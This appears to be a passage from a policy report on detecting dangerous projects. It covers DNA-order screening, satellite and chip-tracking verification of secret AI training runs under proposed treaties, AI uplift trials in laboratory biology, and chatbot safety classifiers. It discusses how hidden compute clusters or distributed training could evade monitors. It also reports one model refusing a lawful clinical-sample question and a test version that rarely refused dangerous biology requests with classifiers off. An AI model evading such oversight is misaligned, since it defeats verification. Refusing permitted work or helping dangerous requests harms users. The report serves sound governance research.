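In a test the GAO reported in 2007, another invented company obtained a licence for radioactive material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The GAO also applied to the state of Maryland on behalf of a second company, but withdrew when officials there said they wanted to visit its office first. The Commission then tightened its procedures so that its staff would visit or meet applicants they did not know.

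### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to the customer's specification. The order contains a sequence written in the four letters that stand for DNA's chemical units. Screening software compares this sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist checks whether the sequence is a cause for concern, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company then decides whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Companies that screen also check who their customers are and where they work.

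Most orders match nothing dangerous, so screening rarely leads to questions about a customer's research. Cryptographic versions can even hide the order from the screener. Tests have found gaps in existing screening systems.

The rules for screening gene synthesis orders are still mostly voluntary or incomplete. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders under a common protocol since 2009. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary.

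In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory if the European Parliament and the member governments approve it. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the US Commerce Department to require screening. Without such laws, a company that doesn't screen can undercut one that does, because screening requires paying specialists.

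#### When the laboratory makes its own DNA

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory from a sequence the user enters, so no outside company has to see the sequence. If the machine has no screening of its own, the only outside records are purchases of the machine and its supplies. These might show how heavily someone uses it, but not what they are making.

As these machines become more capable, Bostrom's proposal to rely on a few closely monitored DNA companies will become less effective, because fewer projects will place orders that anyone can screen.

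Manufacturers can restore some of the protection by checking customers before selling them a machine and by building in software that compares each sequence with a database before the machine makes it. The 2024 American framework covered makers of benchtop equipment as well as companies that sell DNA. But this check would run on a machine in the user's possession, so an outsider would have to trust that the software still worked.

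### Does this count as monitoring people?

Some checks on purchases need no information about individuals, while others collect it about nearly everyone:

| Check | What somebody examines | Who ends up with a record of a named person |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration limit | The product | Nobody |
| Refusal by a seller | One order | Possibly nobody |
| DNA screening | The sequence, then the customer if it matches | The company, which knows its customers anyway |
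| Suspicious transaction report | One order and its buyer | The seller and the authorities |
| Export licence | The item, the buyer and the stated use | The government, though the buyer is usually an organisation |
| Search of a payments register | Everyone who paid a particular firm | The authorities |
| Bank monitoring | The payments of every customer | The bank, and the authorities if it files a report |

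A shopkeeper can refuse to sell a chemical to a stranger without asking for a name or writing anything down, so it is hard to call that surveillance. A report to the police is more intrusive, but it concerns one person and requires a reason. The European Union acknowledges in its regulation that passing on such data interferes with the right to private life, and it applies the usual data protection rules.

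Bank monitoring is much closer to watching people. To recognise an unusual payment, a bank has to know what is usual for that customer, so it keeps and analyses every customer's payment history. If it files a report, a government unit holds information about the customer, and the bank is generally forbidden to tell the customer about it. The customer may have done nothing wrong and will have no opportunity to explain.

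Refusing an order without recording it is the least intrusive response, but the buyer can easily try another seller, who will have no warning. Aldawsari's supplier stopped him by giving his name to the FBI. Sharing reports of refused or suspicious orders, as nuclear exporters do with refused licences, creates far fewer files than recording every sale.

Authorities can also start by looking for goods and end up looking at people. The Norwegian customs adviser was looking for a chemical, and the search led first to a firm and then to everyone who had paid it. The register did not show what any of the 41 had bought, so PST would have had to investigate each of them to find out.

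## Finding large AI computing projects from power, cooling and chips

The purchases and buildings behind a leading AI model are much harder to miss than a $435 chemical order. Training one can take tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses, and the buildings that house the chips usually take a year and a half or more to complete. Several research groups have therefore proposed treaties, none of which is law, that would restrict the largest AI projects and check for secret ones, much as nuclear safeguards do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one of the most detailed drafts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

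### Why the proposals focus on training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to make it safe. They think it could otherwise cause human extinction. How likely that is remains disputed, but governments with milder aims might need similar monitoring. Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the draft treaty, argues in *The Closing Window* that slowing or steering AI development would take largely the same monitoring as halting it.

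Training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities, takes far more equipment than running the finished model, which researchers call *inference*. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. A finished model is also easy to copy. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Training is therefore like producing fissile material, because each is the last step that has to be large.

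Most detailed proposals set a *compute threshold*, an amount of computing above which a rule restricts a project. Scher and colleagues suggest banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitoring those above 10²². Companies have already far exceeded both thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

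*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals. Four would make training illegal above a stated limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A lower limit is harder to enforce because a smaller site can exceed it.

### What a data centre shows from outside

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs conspicuous cooling, as a plutonium reactor does. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds and measures sites for its public database of AI data centres. Its analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory of the same size.

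Analysts can also roughly estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, measured the fans and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed almost exactly the same capacity. But the same method gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, because the analysts had mistaken another type of cooler for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

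Construction gives a monitor more time. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Satellite images can show the land being cleared, then the foundations, the steel frame, the roof and the cooling equipment. In April 2025 the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frame seems to have been only nearing completion in August. Comparing images with announcements showed that the company was exaggerating its progress, and could also show when a government is understating its own.

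Backup generators burn diesel, so their owners normally need an air pollution permit. The application may list the number of generators and the capacity of each, and photographs can then show whether the owner kept to the permit. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but a photograph taken from a plane on 31 March 2025 helped reveal that there were 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

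Electricity use is a weaker signature. A data centre draws a high, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and aluminium smelters also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. A site that generates its own power might not appear in a utility's records, although its turbines might be visible from above.

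Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is easier than finding one in a whole country. Epoch AI usually learns about a site from an announcement, a news report or another database before looking for it in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists also considers the images better for following construction than for finding data centres from scratch. Commercial images cost at least about $15 per square kilometre, so covering 10 million square kilometres once would cost at least about $150 million. Large governments have their own satellites, but they would have to search for a secret project without a public announcement to narrow the area.

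### Where satellite detection stops

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated the size of the smallest data centre that existing methods can find. They measured size in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the AI computing that a single Nvidia H100 chip provides. With its supporting equipment, an H100 draws roughly one kilowatt or somewhat more. They concluded that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents.

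The limit depends mainly on cooling. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A small building with a large cooling plant is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

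A 1-megawatt site, with about 1,000 H100-equivalents, can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioning that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

There is little direct evidence for the 10-megawatt figure. It comes from a program, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that judges whether a site is a data centre. The program found every sampled data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one open analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies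 may have better methods.

Sales records and company reports cover more of the world's chips than satellite images do, but they don't necessarily show where the chips are. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, analysts had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed about 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. The sites they had located held only 15 per cent of the total.

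That percentage reflects how far the search had got more than how many sites could be found. Epoch AI, which compiled the data, now estimates that the sites in its database account for 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The earlier figure was a share of chips, so the two are not strictly comparable. The database also concentrates on the largest sites and is more likely to miss data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing.

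The 10-megawatt threshold also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they thought the larger ones would be hard to hide. Chip records set only a loose upper limit. Further work could probably trace many of the 4.5 million chips, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for.

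### The gap between 10,000 chips and 16

Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The smallest site that satellites can reliably detect is 625 times that size. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025 and use roughly as much power as two or three home chargers for electric cars.

They chose this limit partly because 16 chips would take a long time to break the proposed ban on training. They assume that an H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run achieves half of that. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and reaching 10²⁴ would take:

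10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

Larger clusters would take much less time:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts or more | A large complex with a substation | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant that is unusually large for the building | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like a hospital's | 12 days |
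| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 117 days |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

A site with 10,000 chips could exceed the limit just over a day after starting up. Detecting its heat would leave almost no time to respond, so a monitor would need to find the site during construction or notice the chip purchase. A site with 1,000 chips is a harder case for a monitor, because satellites would probably miss it even though it could exceed the limit in less than two weeks.

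Scher and colleagues don't expect satellites to find the small clusters. Owners would have to report their chips, and authorities would check these reports against manufacturers' sales records. Investigators would also interview data centre technicians, watch the black market and encourage whistleblowers. Owners of small clusters would generally have to move them into monitored facilities, but could keep using them remotely.

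The plan allows one day to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. According to the plan, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, sites with 10,000 probably are too, sites with 1,000 may or may not be, and finding sites with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten reached a similar conclusion. In both accounts, a monitor looking for sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips has to depend much more on transaction records and on people who are willing to talk.

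### How quickly a dangerous project could shrink

Better algorithms and training data steadily reduce the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. A project that needs 10,000 chips this year will therefore need fewer next year to train an equally able model in the same amount of time.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects several estimates of this trend. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the computing needed for training halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The halving time is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Another estimate found that better algorithms cut the cost of running models by a factor of 3.22 a year.

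Other estimates suggest a faster fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) estimates that it falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about tenfold, but its individual results range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. The highest overall estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That estimate is more useful as a warning than as a forecast because it depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

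Suppose a dangerous project needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today, just enough for satellites to detect it reliably. These rates imply the following times until smaller clusters would be enough:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 100 are enough | Until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 2.3 years | 4.7 years | 6.5 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 2.8 years |
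| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 19 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the project would fit in a shipping container in less than five years. The number of chips a dangerous model would need at the starting point is also uncertain because, as Barnett stresses, nobody can tell what abilities a model will have until it is trained.

Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They propose restricting some AI research, partly to prevent such jumps. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a 10-megawatt building can hold more H100-equivalents than it used to. A method that detects power use will therefore miss increasing amounts of computing.

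### Following chips from the factory

Tracking AI chips is feasible because their production depends on a few companies, and it does not require anyone to recognise a building. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

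Under the draft treaty, inspectors would track each new chip from fabrication, through testing and packaging, to installation in a monitored data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to hold up better than satellite detection as dangerous projects need less compute. A small data centre looks more ordinary than a large one, but tracking can reveal a missing chip whether it belongs to a cluster of 16 or 10,000. Stealing enough chips would become easier as projects needed fewer, but tracking would not stop working at any particular size. A secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today. If simpler chips eventually became good enough, secret factories might become possible, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres using their chips.

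Chips are also easier to count than plutonium because each chip can have a serial number, whereas a large reprocessing plant can measure its plutonium only to within about 1 per cent. But the count would have to be extremely accurate, because an error of 1 per cent in 20.2 million chips would leave 202,000 unaccounted for, enough for more than 12,000 clusters of 16.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and ordinary sales records may not show where those chips went. Even perfect monitoring of new production would leave existing chips available for a secret project. Barnett therefore wants governments to find existing stockpiles and require tamper-resistant location tracking in the next generation of chips, without waiting for a treaty. He also suggests selling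 fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them remote access instead, which would keep most chips in large, visible data centres.

### Training spread over many sites

The chips in a training run normally exchange so much data that they have to be close together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer methods that greatly reduce this exchange. These methods could let a large company train one model across several distant data centres, or let a community of smaller participants train one over the internet.

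A company that links its own large data centres is still easy to detect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run split among a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres. Each site would use more than 800 megawatts on average, about eighty times the satellite threshold. Companies would split the run to get enough electricity, not to hide it, and Epoch AI expects them to build individual sites of several gigawatts first.

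Many small sites would be a much more serious problem. A hundred sites with 100 H100-equivalents each have as much computing power as one site with 10,000, but none of them would look unusual from outside. Chip tracking would still help, because somebody would have to obtain all the chips. According to Barnett, governments could also limit the memory in unmonitored clusters, monitor smaller clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Monitoring smaller clusters would affect more lawful owners, and searching internet traffic comes close to monitoring people.

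*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, the largest training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade. It is unclear whether distributed training, with so little communication between sites, can keep up with the leading models. If it can't, a secret project using it would have to accept a weaker model or a longer run, which would give a monitor more time.

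### Would a secret project be caught?

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement they propose would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. A large project needs chips, electricity, cooling, builders, technicians and researchers, and hiding one of these does not hide the others. Inspectors could visit every site with unexplained power use, and check that aluminium smelters had not become data centres. They also expect whistleblowers, since governments would probably adopt such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI.

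Nuclear history partly supports this argument. People provided decisive early information about Natanz and al-Kibar, and a large AI project would also involve many people. But Iran's centrifuge programme ran in secret for more than 15 years, and a warning that late would be useless against a training run that takes days or months.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They concluded that a wealthy state could probably train a model on the seabed, but only at great expense and with long delays. Repairs would be especially difficult, and even on land, a Meta training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. An underwater site might escape detection once it was running, but satellites could watch the shipyards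 and cable-laying ships it would need for construction and maintenance. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Those sites would be easier to build without attracting attention, so this conclusion is only partly reassuring.

The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images can confirm construction and support broad estimates of a site's capacity, though it accepts that they can't show the chips. It reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to determine from such images how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. For a treaty, a broad estimate may be enough to justify an inspection, and inspectors could then count the chips.

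*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents Mueller as the strongest sceptic. He argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he calls unrealistic at best. This objection is too strong for projects that need tens of thousands of chips from a handful of factories, because governments can monitor those factories without controlling every computer.

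The objection becomes stronger as projects need fewer chips. A state that needed 100,000 chips today would run a serious risk of discovery, even if it hid the building well. Satellites would be unlikely to find a group that needed only 1,000, but buying the chips might still leave a record. Barnett expects rules based on computing power to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Millions of people already own such chips for gaming, so tracking purchases would not single out a dangerous project either.

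## Recognising when only a computer or a mind is left to watch

While a weapons project still needs unusual materials, an outside supplier or a large machine, a monitor can look for a building, an order or an electricity load. Once no remaining step needs any of these, only people and their own computers are left to monitor.

The three conditions should be read narrowly. Matter is unusual if few people have a lawful reason to hold it, as with plutonium. An outside supplier counts only if the order would look different from ordinary trade, so a shop that sells laptops doesn't count. A machine is large if an outsider could pick out the building that houses it.

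The word "remaining" matters because the same weapon can be on either side of the line at different times. Someone who still has to enrich uranium is far from the line, but stealing enough enriched uranium would take them almost across it.

| Project | What the builder still needs | Past the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb, starting from natural uranium | Fissile material, and a reactor or centrifuges to make it | No |
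| Nuclear bomb, with the fissile material in hand | A private place to assemble it | Almost |
| Training a leading AI model | Tens of thousands of specialised chips | No |
| Running a small AI model that somebody else has published | A home computer | Yes |
| Malware for common computers | A laptop | Yes |
| Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb | Household objects | Yes |

Biological projects are harder to classify because the traces they leave depend on what the builder already owns and knows how to do. An assessor should check every route the builder could manage, since a project belongs in this category if even one route leaves only a computer or a mind to watch.

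When only a computer or a mind is left to watch, a project can still be discovered, for example if the builder boasts or a relative calls the police. But nobody can search for it without collecting information about individuals.

### A bomb design from open sources

Some steps consist entirely of reading, thinking and calculating. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far such work could go. The name referred to the worry that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has released the surviving records.

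In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon for an imaginary small country. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only public literature and the laboratory's unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

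The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years, and submitted the design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, eventually told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from.

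Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it, and he placed these three in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research.

A monitor outside the project would have needed to know what the physicists were reading and why to detect this work. Governments have mostly tried to protect the information instead. When officials declassified parts of the reports decades later, they still blacked out the list of public sources. Withholding such a list doesn't require watching readers, but it offers limited protection because the physicists had found those sources without a list.

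The imaginary country still needed plutonium. An appendix on costs assumed a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, with several hundred staff and a typical price of $60 million. Such a reactor would give off about nine times as much heat as one that makes a single bomb's worth of plutonium a year. So although the design work left only a computer or a mind to watch, the project as a whole would still have left large physical traces.

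### Weapons made of software

The author of malware, software written to damage or take over computers, can design, build and test it on one ordinary machine and deliver it over the internet, without needing anything as visible as a reactor. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He had prepared it without a site that anyone could photograph or a purchase that anyone could report. By a common estimate, it infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time.

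Reading Morris's code beforehand might not have revealed its purpose. He said he had not meant to cause damage, and security researchers write similar programs to find flaws so that somebody can fix them. Malware is therefore dual-use, much as a biology laboratory is, but writing it doesn't require a specialised facility that could be watched.

Some malware requires unusual equipment. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, reportedly tested it on real centrifuges of the same type. A software project can therefore leave physical traces when its target is unusual. Malware aimed at common computers doesn't need special equipment, because its author already owns an example of the target.

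Defenders often first see malware when it reaches their networks, which is too late to count as detecting preparation. They can still limit the harm by repairing the flaw it uses, so protecting likely targets is a better use of resources than searching for the people who write malware.

AI models can move other kinds of preparation onto a private computer. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced. A small model can run without the conspicuous data centre used to train it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, make specialised biological design tools more accessible to novices. A builder who once needed a trained colleague for the design might manage without one, leaving one fewer person who could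 reveal the project.

### The argument from hands-on skill

Designs and instructions may not be enough to make a weapon. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether a cell culture is healthy. If making a weapon depends on it, a builder with perfect instructions still has to practise, recruit someone who has the skill, or fail repeatedly for a long time.

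Frank made a version of this argument when he introduced the Nth Country results. He thought most technical people knew that understanding is much harder to transfer than blueprints, though many people after the war had believed that a few sheets of paper could carry the secret of the bomb to another country.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded in a 1995 article that nuclear weapons design depends on judgement which designers pass on by working together. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, much of that judgement would disappear, and the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" the bomb. The National Security Archive calls their article the classic statement of this argument. Bostrom starts from the opposite premise, that civilisation can invent things but cannot un-invent them. The disagreement is partly about what an invention includes, since the ability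 to build a reliable bomb might be lost even though the basic idea would survive in any library.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), using interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She found that biological weapons programmes were difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, whatever their budgets. Their results depended heavily on whether an organisation kept experienced people together and let them share what they knew. Aum Shinrikyo's experience is consistent with this, since the sect had money and staff but produced a harmless strain of anthrax.

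The need for skill can make a project easier to detect, because practice takes time and uses up supplies, and a team includes more people who might defect or complain. But these are weaker traces than a reactor's heat. Practising basic laboratory technique looks the same as studying biology, and a skilled builder working alone has already done the practising, so a very hard step can leave no visible trace.

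Researchers disagree about how hard the skills are to acquire. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating tacit knowledge as one barrier. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor, or weeks without one. Learning to run a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it.

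They also point out that basic skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering living things. If they are right about which skills matter, looking for people with basic training would still leave a very large group, mostly blameless. On Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, however, a lone builder would usually fail, and a project with a good chance of success would be big enough for somebody to notice.

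### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

AI could weaken the barrier by giving novices advice they would otherwise need from an expert. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It was unclear whether a novice could use such advice at a laboratory bench.

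*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Active Site, an American nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. It randomly gave 77 of them internet access plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 internet access alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked with a harmless virus and without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

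Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

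The trial gives only weak evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. These data are consistent with a modest benefit or no benefit, but not with a fivefold one.

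Experts had expected more success in both groups. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. The work was harder for beginners than the specialists had thought, which supports the argument from tacit knowledge.

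The results were very different on tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems for up to 13 hours, and those with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. AI therefore seems to help first with the steps that were already the least visible.

#### Was it the hands or the advice?

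*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines participants' chat transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial. It focuses on one task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer and continued with work by hand.

In the original count, 56 members of the AI group had chosen the right materials and 12 of them went on to succeed, a rate of 21 per cent. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41 per cent. The higher rate weakens the case that poor manual skill was the main problem.

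Bad advice from AI models therefore explains much of what had looked like a lack of manual skill, and models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41 per cent may overstate how easy the manual work is, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful. Even so, the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with current models.

The trial also left out the steps that matter most for detection. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, so nobody had to rent a room, order anything or explain a purchase. Even if a later trial found that AI made every novice competent at lab work, novices working on their own would still have to make those purchases. Better advice replaces colleagues and training and saves some months of work, but it doesn't directly remove the need for materials, suppliers and machines, which are what the test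 for crossing the line covers.

Automation may further reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. Users need less practical expertise, but people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. If such laboratories sell their services, they can check their customers, as DNA companies do. A builder who owned one would avoid that check by an outside supplier, but buying and stocking the laboratory would leave records.

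### Restricting research as well as computers

AI treaties also have to deal with steps that happen in people's heads, since a researcher anywhere can think of an algorithm that reduces the number of chips a project needs. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to restrict AI research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. They would keep the restrictions as narrow as possible and exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

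To check compliance, governments would gather intelligence, interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Other proposals include interviews or monitoring of where researchers work. These measures involve watching people, which their supporters accept because tracking chips alone would not be enough.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Ten thousand people is about one in 800,000 of the world's population, so watching them would be much closer to Bostrom's background checks for laboratory staff than to his sensor for everybody. It would still be a heavier burden than a chip registry, because an interviewer has to ask what people have been working on, and an honest answer may include ideas they have never tried.

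A list of known experts will also miss newcomers. A list of American bomb designers in 1964 would not have included Dobson, Pipkorn or Selden. If AI systems take over more of the research, the people directing them may need less skill, and the list would have to grow.

Under one part of the plan, inspectors would look for traces of research without questioning anyone. They would check that medium-sized training runs (10²² to 10²⁴ operations) use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. But smaller runs would need no approval, and sixteen H100 chips could reach 10²² operations in about a week. The check would therefore catch a new idea only when somebody tried to use it at a larger scale, which may be early enough if the danger comes only from large models.

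### Chat logs

Many people now discuss their plans and problems with AI systems that run on a company's servers. The company can record these conversations, so some thinking that once left no trace outside a notebook now leaves one. Although the log is nominally a record of a machine's activity, its contents are much closer to a diary than to an electricity reading.

Companies use what people type in two different ways, one of which is to block an answer. Software called a classifier examines a request or a reply and stops it if the subject looks dangerous. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes two layers of protection in OpenAI's latest flagship model, which came out in November 2026. The model is trained to refuse some biological requests, and separate classifiers check the conversation. In an early test version with the classifiers off, the model rarely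 refused one category of dangerous request. OpenAI changed the model after SecureBio reported the problem. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

Blocking, like a shopkeeper's refusal, doesn't require anyone to know who the user is, but it can obstruct lawful work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, describes asking several models a question about preparing clinical samples in September. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while an older Claude model and four open-weight models answered.

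The other use is to report a user to the police, which does require a name. OpenAI's handling of one account in Canada has caused a bitter dispute over such reports.

#### The Tumbler Ridge account

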